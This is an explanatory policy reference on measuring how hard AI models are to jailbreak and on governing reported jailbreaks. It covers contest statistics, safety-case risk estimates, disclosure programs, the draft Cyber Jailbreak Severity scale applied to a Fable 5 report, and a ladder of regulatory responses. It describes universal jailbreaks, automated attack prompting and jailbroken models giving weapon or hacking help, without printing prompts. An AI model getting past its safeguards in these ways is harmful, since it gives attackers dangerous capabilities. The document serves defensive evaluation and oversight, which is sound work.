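In the contest for Anthropic's newest classifier system, nobody got all eight questions answered in about 198,000 attempts. Suppose for a moment that the attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success. The highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with no successes, known as the 95% upper bound, solves

(1 − *p*)<sup>198,000</sup> = 0.05

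This gives *p* ≈ 3/198,000, or about 1.5 in 100,000. If the true rate were any higher, 198,000 attempts would all fail less than 5% of the time.

That sounds tiny, but an attacker who made 100,000 attempts at that rate would succeed with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.000015)<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ 0.78

The true chance may be far below 78%, but the contest alone can't rule that figure out. To bring the upper limit below 5%, testers would need about 5.8 million attempts without a success, which would take roughly 51,000 hours at the pace of Anthropic's contest. The contest also produced one high-risk jailbreak, which got the model to answer at least six questions. For jailbreaks of that kind, the upper bound is about 2.4 in 100,000, and the attacker's chance could be as high as 91%.

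Real attempts aren't independent, which can make these figures misleading in either direction. Participants made nearly two attempts a minute, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. The thousandth variation on an idea that doesn't work adds little evidence, and 198,000 attempts may amount to only a few hundred different ideas. The success rate also changes as attackers learn from failures and from each other. For both reasons, the bound may be too reassuring.

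The 78% may equally be too high. The attacker's 100,000 tries would also be mostly variations on a few ideas, and the provider would probably close the account long before the last try. Many criminals are less skilled than people who enter jailbreak contests.

Counting people may be better than counting attempts. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first contest found a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the share of such participants who would find one. In the public contest that followed, on a different version of the system, four of 339 participants (1.2%) got through every question. That rate is within the bound, although only one of the four had clearly used a universal jailbreak.

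The sample threshold also requires too few experts. If one expert in ten could break a service within 40 hours, two experts chosen at random would both fail 81% of the time, and the service would pass. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten could do it, officials would need 29 randomly chosen experts to try and all fail.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates when a test with no failures is informative. A modest test is enough for common failures. A model that fails on 1% of prompts, for example, has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without a failure. But even a huge test provides little evidence about rare failures. Suppose officials want to know whether a model's failure rate is at some dangerous level or half that. If the model gets through 100,000 prompts without a failure, the odds in favor of the lower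 rate double only if the dangerous level is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that level, Kaur argues, officials should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

Skilled testers can provide much stronger evidence if they break unsafe systems more often than safe ones. In Kaur's example, a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a new system, the odds that the system is safe become nine times higher. A benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the team broke 90% of both kinds, its failure to break a new system would not change the odds.

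A regulator also learns little from AISI breaking a system, because AISI had broken every system it had tested by the end of 2025. The number of hours AISI needed is more informative. A regulator could calibrate a new team by first having it attack several systems whose strength other testers had already measured.

### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

Even an accurate number of hours doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to offer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that testers usually stop once the model produces something harmful. They also rarely measure what the same person could do with only ordinary tools such as web search.

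Clymer and colleagues try to close this gap with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who try to cause large-scale harm. The expected damage per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after working for time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people keep trying before they give up. The developer calculates *R* without the model and again with the guarded model, and the difference is the model's uplift.

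The red-team results enter the calculation through *p*(*t*). Clymer and colleagues assume that someone using the guarded model makes the same requests as someone using an unguarded one, but loses time getting past the safeguards. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, half of them give up after 10 weeks and half after 30, and they lose two hours to the safeguards for every hour of useful work.

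| | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 30 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Unguarded model | 2% | 6% | 4 |
| Guarded model | 0% | 2% | 1 |

People make as much progress in 30 weeks with the guarded model as in 10 weeks with the unguarded one. The safeguards cut the number of successes the model adds each year from 3.5 to 0.5. If each success did $1 billion of damage, the guarded model would still add $500 million a year in expected harm, and officials would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

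The argument also covers the period after release, when the hypothetical developer keeps paying people to look for jailbreaks and promises to bring the risk back down within a month if it approaches the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit because a novice's project takes a long time, so a one-month response was fast enough.

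AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one way to connect test results to release decisions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think a developer can compensate by choosing sufficiently cautious figures.

The inputs are the weakest part of the estimate, because experts have to guess how many people make serious attempts, how long they persist and how much damage they would do, with little data to check their guesses against. The estimate is proportional to the number of attempts, so if 1,000 people a year tried instead of 100, the guarded model in the example would add five successes a year instead of 0.5.

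The model also assumes that attempts are independent and that their number is fixed. But a jailbreak posted online helps many attackers at once, and the publicity might attract new ones. The model further assumes that time is the only thing the AI changes, although a good assistant might also give a nervous beginner the confidence to start.

The method suits slow projects, such as making a biological weapon, much better than attacks that need only a few requests. If someone can do serious damage within days of finding a jailbreak, a one-month response comes too late, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem unsolved. This probably applies to much of hacking. Their focus on novices also leaves out intelligence services and well-funded criminals. A safety case is still better than a bare number of hours, because a regulator can see which guess the conclusion depends on and challenge it.

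### Who does the testing

Government testers don't profit when a model passes. AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. But both companies take part voluntarily, so either could stop cooperating if it dislikes the results.

In the United States, the public learned of CAISI's favorable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, which did not give the number of hours spent testing, the tasks or the testers' level of access. Without those details, nobody could use the verdict to check whether the model meets a threshold like the sample one. Official testers should publish them, even if they keep the jailbreaks secret.

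Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report, bring in many more people and can run for as long as the model is on sale. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* looks for universal jailbreaks and checks whether the company's monitoring detects the attempts. However, the company sets the rewards and judges the reports. A month with few reports may mean that the safeguards are strong, or that skilled people were working on something else.

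Evaluators could learn more by working inside a company. They could examine the safeguards behind a refusal, which outsiders can't see, and check whether the company tests its models as it claims to. The company would probably want to redact confidential details from their reports, and it could also use redactions to hide weaknesses in its classifiers. Regulators could get around this by requiring the full report and letting the company redact only the public version.

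### How to recognize a poor test

The timing of discoveries can show that a test was too short. If testers are still finding new jailbreaks when the test ends, they would probably have found more with extra time. But a long period without discoveries doesn't prove that the test was long enough. Anthropic's public contest in 2025 would have produced a clean pass if it had ended after five days instead of seven.

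A developer that chooses its own testers can pick people who are inexperienced, friendly or used to its products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results depend on who the testers are, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they make. A poor choice becomes obvious when outsiders quickly break a system that the chosen team had cleared. It is better for the regulator to catch the problem before release by drawing some testers from a common pool and sending the same people to every company.

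If a service blocks nearly everything on old tasks but does much worse on new ones, its developer has probably trained it on the test. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on artificial benchmarks can cause this gap even when the developer doesn't intend to cheat. Clymer and colleagues would bar the developer from training on the testers' attacks, except through the same routine repairs it makes to the service it offers the public.

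Tests that rely only on human attackers can also make a model look harder to jailbreak than it is. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI staff using a custom program to send a model thousands of automated prompts until one worked. Nobody broke Anthropic's third classifier design during its paid contest, but experts with automated tools broke it outside the contest. When software finds in an afternoon what people missed in a month, the hours people spent greatly overstate the effort an attack takes. Officials should run automated attacks alongside human ones and judge the service by whichever succeeds with less effort.

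## Judging a reported jailbreak and choosing the response

Even careful tests before release will miss some jailbreaks, so a regulator also needs a way to handle the ones people report afterwards. The US government had no settled procedure for this when it learned of Amazon's finding in June 2026.

Two weeks later, CNAS proposed a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. Their staff would receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, and try it on other companies' models. They would then rate its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide what to tell the public. The two agencies would also meet model providers every month to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

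### Where to send a report

People who find a jailbreak often have nowhere good to report it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given clear instructions for making a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he has long experience of outside testing and a stake in there being more of it.

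In August 2026, researchers found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered outsiders a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google's users could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programs for jailbreaks related to weapons, which researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Such an agreement may prevent a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

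After the shutdown, Anthropic set up a much more open program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the program doesn't pay for reports, and a criminal might pay well for a working jailbreak.

Developers may also prefer not to receive reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A regulator could counter this by requiring developers to accept reports and by treating a fast repair as evidence of reasonable care.

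Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose eventually sending jailbreak reports to an independent clearinghouse based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has collected reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs among companies since 1988. The clearinghouse would vet the people submitting reports, notify every affected company at once, and pay rewards from a fund that the developers finance. It would also publish how many jailbreaks people found in each model, how severe they were, and how long repairs took. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a bounty program is finding serious problems.

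A small version of this already exists in FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from six American universities released in July 2026. It sends reports about AI models to the CERT center, but it depends on developers choosing to cooperate.

### Reproducing the result

Before acting on a reported jailbreak, officials should repeat it on the current version of the service and record how many attempts it takes. Otherwise a company could get a rival's product withdrawn with a weak or exaggerated report.

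They also need to find out what else the technique can do. A responsible researcher may stop at a harmless demonstration because going further could break the provider's rules or the law. Government testers can try the same method on harder tasks in a sealed environment. This would address the concern of the June order's defenders that a harmless demonstration can point to a serious weakness.

Running the reporter's tasks on other public models is quicker and cheaper. In June, someone could probably have run Amazon's tasks on GPT-5.5 in an afternoon.

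### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with its partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

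| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single software flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
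| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies. It is separate from ease of weaponization, which is higher when the user needs less skill with language models. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws and only an expert can tell which two are real, the gain is lower because the attacker still has to supply that expertise.

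Assessors add the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A lesson on SQL injection, a common attack on databases, rates CJS-0 because any tutorial covers the same material.

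Adding the scores makes sense if each works roughly like a logarithm, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. The harm from a jailbreak is roughly how much it helps with one attack, multiplied by how many kinds of attack it covers and by how many people can obtain and use it.

This also explains why a score of zero for capability gain ends the rating at CJS-0. If the help is worth nothing, the product is zero no matter how many people have the technique. If the scores were added instead, high scores on the other three axes could make a famous prompt look dangerous even if it revealed only textbook material. A zero for breadth doesn't end the rating, because a technique that works on only one flaw can still be enough to cause harm.

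Assessors can raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, it can't be fixed soon, or it becomes worse when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks. This rule prevents a company from calculating a high level and then using its discretion to reduce it, but the company can still give low scores on the axes when calculating the level.

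### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that a huge number of Java programs used. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over servers remotely.

If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been very large. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today provides no gain and is rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, but attackers' other tools have improved.

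The 2021 case also shows why assessors need the power to raise the calculated level. A technique that worked only on Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, and if a trusted reporter kept it secret, it would also score zero for discoverability. The total might then look moderate even though the flaw endangered much of the internet. Anthropic mentions a new critical flaw in widely used software as a case where assessors might raise the level.

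### Rating the Fable 5 report

The following ratings of Amazon's technique are this reference's own estimates, based on publicly known facts. The middle column uses what Amazon's researchers are known to have obtained. The last column assumes that the same technique could also have unlocked hacking abilities that only Mythos-class models had, a possibility officials could not rule out on June 12.

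| Axis | Known results | If the technique had reached further |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, since weaker public models did the same tasks | High |
| Breadth | Low to medium, with several flaws found and one exploit demonstrated | Medium to high |
| Ease of weaponization | Medium, since the request was simple but the researchers took several manual steps | Medium |
| Discoverability | Low while the report was confidential, high after the press described the method | The same |
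| Estimated level | CJS-0 | CJS-2 or CJS-3 |

The known results rate CJS-0 because of the first row alone. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the remaining scores don't matter.

The last column is much less certain, but it better reflects what worried the government. It also shows how much depended on a question testers could have investigated. Even under the worse assumption, the technique would probably have stayed below the critical level, because it took manual work and few people knew about it at first.

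Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It would almost certainly rate higher than Amazon's technique on breadth, and it might rate higher overall if the help went beyond what other tools offer.

### The CNAS alternative

CNAS proposed its own four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three roughly match Anthropic's. Universality corresponds to breadth, but it also covers techniques that work across fields, such as hacking and biology. Unlocks corresponds to capability gain, and diffusion to discoverability. Within diffusion, CNAS usefully distinguishes publishing a technique, which others must still adapt, from publishing a finished prompt, which anyone can copy.

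Anthropic's draft has no direct equivalent of depth, which is how long a conversation or task a jailbreak works for. A measure of depth would have reflected the AI Security Institute's progress against Fable 5 before launch. Some of that progress would probably count under ease of weaponization on Anthropic's scale, since an attacker has less to do when the model completes a long task.

CNAS offers no points or formula, so two assessors could agree on all four axes and still disagree on overall severity. But its approach is easier to apply outside cybersecurity. A regulator could reasonably use Anthropic's arithmetic and add depth as a fifth axis.

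Another scheme comes from 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that reflects how many models and vendors a technique affects, how well it works across subjects and how dangerous the answers are. Counting vendors helps in choosing the response, because each affected vendor needs its own repair.

### Moving baselines and interested raters

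Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is awkward when those tools include rival models that people can also jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each. If assessors count everything an attacker could get from those models as already available, a jailbreak of a better-guarded model may appear to add little.

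Taken to an extreme, this creates a loophole when one new technique unlocks the same dangerous ability in every leading model. Each company could compare its jailbroken model with its competitors' jailbroken models, find no difference and report CJS-0. Assessors can avoid this by comparing what the jailbroken model can do with what attackers could do before anyone had the new technique. They would also have to decide whether older jailbreaks of rival models belong in the baseline. A public jailbreak that takes few resources to use probably does, at least until the rival fixes it.

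Ratings will also go out of date as competitors release stronger models. Each published rating should therefore include a date and list the tools assessors used for comparison. A company could ask for a lower rating later but would have to show which tools had caught up.

The more obvious problem is that developers rate jailbreaks of their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the testers' findings are and decide alone when to fix the flaws. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood attack, so they have a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor.

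Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal a rating to an independent expert. A company could override the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to include the override in published statistics. For serious cases, it would be simpler to have CAISI rate the jailbreak and let the company appeal. But officials who have already ordered a shutdown may want a high rating to justify it, so the people who rate a jailbreak should not also choose the response.

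### Lessons from software flaws

Anthropic modeled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades. A shared score lets a software company, its customers and a government agency discuss a flaw without first arguing about what "serious" means. AI developers and officials had no such shared scale for jailbreaks in June.

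CVSS itself would not work well for jailbreaks. Barlow (2026) explains in *Beyond CVSS* that CVSS measures damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. An AI model can give someone dangerous instructions while the system it runs on stays secure. The harm happens outside that system and depends on what the user does next, which is much harder to measure than whether a flaw lets an intruder read a database.

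Security teams also learned that a severity score is a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity worked no better than choosing at random. The main reason is that attackers never use most flaws. A newer system estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and organizations that use it can get the same protection with about an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS.

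Anthropic's draft includes ease and discoverability, which help indicate how likely an attack is, but neither measures whether attackers are using a technique. Evidence of such use may exist, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. A provider that finds a technique in its own logs should treat it as more urgent than the same technique in a researcher's report.

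Resilient Cyber adds that the danger of a jailbreak depends on where a company uses the model. The same jailbreak is much worse in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. A single score for the model can't reflect that difference, so businesses that build on it will have to make their own assessments. The newsletter doubts that most will do so, since few did with CVSS.

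Jailbreaks are in one respect easier to manage than software flaws, because the provider of a hosted model can change its safeguards for everyone at once. When a software company publishes a repair, millions of customers may take months to install it. A fast repair is therefore realistic for a hosted model, which weakens the case for shutting down the service in the meantime.

### From draft to standard

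Anthropic's draft is not yet an agreed standard, and the company was still calling it an early draft in late November 2026. That month, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in the style of CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the Forum grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble parts of Anthropic's draft. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI all belong to the Forum, so its version has a better chance of wide use. It is unclear whether the Forum means to replace Anthropic's scale, and no regulator appears to have adopted either.

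If the Forum controlled the scale, the companies being judged would still be in charge of it. Resilient Cyber favors an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, with participants from government and the AI industry. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the case for a shared scale doesn't depend on which body runs it, because a "high" rating will mean little if every developer and regulator uses a different scale.

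### A ladder of responses

A severity level is useful only if it leads to a predictable response. CNAS lists possible measures, from patching one jailbreak to cutting off public access, but doesn't tie them to specific ratings or deadlines. The table below illustrates how a regulator could do so for a hosted model, using round numbers.

| Response | Severity that would justify it | Time allowed | What officials owe the company |
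|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the reported technique | CJS-1 or CJS-2 | 30 days | The full technique, so that staff can reproduce it |
| Tighten filters on the whole subject | CJS-3, or CJS-2 if variants keep getting past the patch | Three days | The technique and the results from other models |
| Limit the affected ability to users with verified identities | CJS-3, if tighter filters don't stop the technique | Two weeks | The same evidence and a chance to propose another solution |
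| Suspend public access | CJS-4, or CJS-3 if attacks are under way and nothing milder works | 24 hours, or less during an attack | A written order with reasons, all the evidence that day, and an independent review within three days |
| Recall the model until officials approve its return | CJS-4, if the company can't fix the problem during a suspension | After a hearing | Advance notice, a full hearing and an appeal to a court |

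A CJS-0 report would require no action beyond a record, though a company could fix the problem anyway.

The steps are ordered by how much they burden lawful users, not by how long they take. Training a new classifier took Anthropic more than two weeks in June, but lowering the cut-off of an existing one should be much faster. A company could tighten its filters at once, accept more false positives for a few weeks, and relax the filters when the patch is ready. Officials should then test the patch themselves. According to Resilient Cyber, CAISI tested Fable 5's new classifier and confirmed the success rate that Anthropic had reported.

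Identity checks suit abilities that many professionals need, such as writing exploits. They make it harder for banned users to return and easier for the police to find someone who causes harm.

A suspension doesn't have to cover the whole model. Anthropic already had a system for sending risky requests to Opus 4.8. Officials could have asked the company to send all security-related work there until they understood Amazon's technique. Programmers would have lost some help, but people using Fable 5 to draft letters or analyze sales figures would have noticed no change.

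The deadline for responding to a jailbreak should depend partly on how many people know the technique. While only a trusted reporter, the company and a few officials know it, each day of delay adds little risk, and a sudden shutdown may draw attention to the technique. Once someone posts a working prompt online, the same delay could be dangerous. The discoverability score can change overnight, so officials should review the rating whenever a technique leaks.

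The government can also protect likely targets. If a jailbreak exposes flaws in software that hospitals use, CNAS would have officials help secure those systems while the developer works on the model. This is especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

### Ninety minutes or a court hearing

A deadline as short as the 90 minutes Anthropic reportedly got in June can be reasonable while attackers are using a critical jailbreak. Officials should reserve such deadlines for that situation, because they leave no time to repair anything or challenge the evidence.

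On the estimates above, Amazon's technique would have required no action or, under the worse assumption, a patch or tighter filters within days. Officials also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, which a severity scale for jailbreaks can't be used to assess. Officials should have raised that concern separately, with its own evidence, so that Anthropic could respond.

Anthropic's draft bill goes to the other extreme, since officials would first have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from mistaken or politically motivated orders. But a jailbreak that let criminals shut down several hospitals might not count as catastrophic, and officials might not be able to prove that an attack was imminent until it had begun.

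The high burden of proof is a bigger obstacle than the court. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and in emergencies before hearing from the other side. An order issued that way normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A law on jailbreaks could work similarly. Officials would need solid evidence of a serious new ability before suspending a model for two weeks, and much stronger evidence to keep it offline longer. Such an order taking effect on June 12 would have expired on June 26 without an extension, four days before the government lifted its controls on Fable 5.

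The order should also state what would end it, for example a repair that blocks the technique and its known variants in 99% of government tests. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic included no such target. If some of the evidence is classified, officials could show it to company staff with security clearances and to an independent reviewer. They have no good reason to withhold the jailbreak itself from the company, since only its staff can fix it.

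### What to publish afterwards

Once the company has repaired the model, the public should learn that the jailbreak existed, how severe it was and how long the repair took. The finished prompt and the harmful answers should stay secret, since they could help someone attack another model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want nondisclosure agreements to let researchers describe their work in general terms after the repair or after a set period, and warn governments and other affected companies at any time.

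In traditional software security, researchers usually waited a few months before publishing a vulnerability. A hosted model should need less time, because its provider can protect every user at once. But the wait should last until all affected companies have had a chance to act, or the first company's announcement may lead attackers to its competitors.
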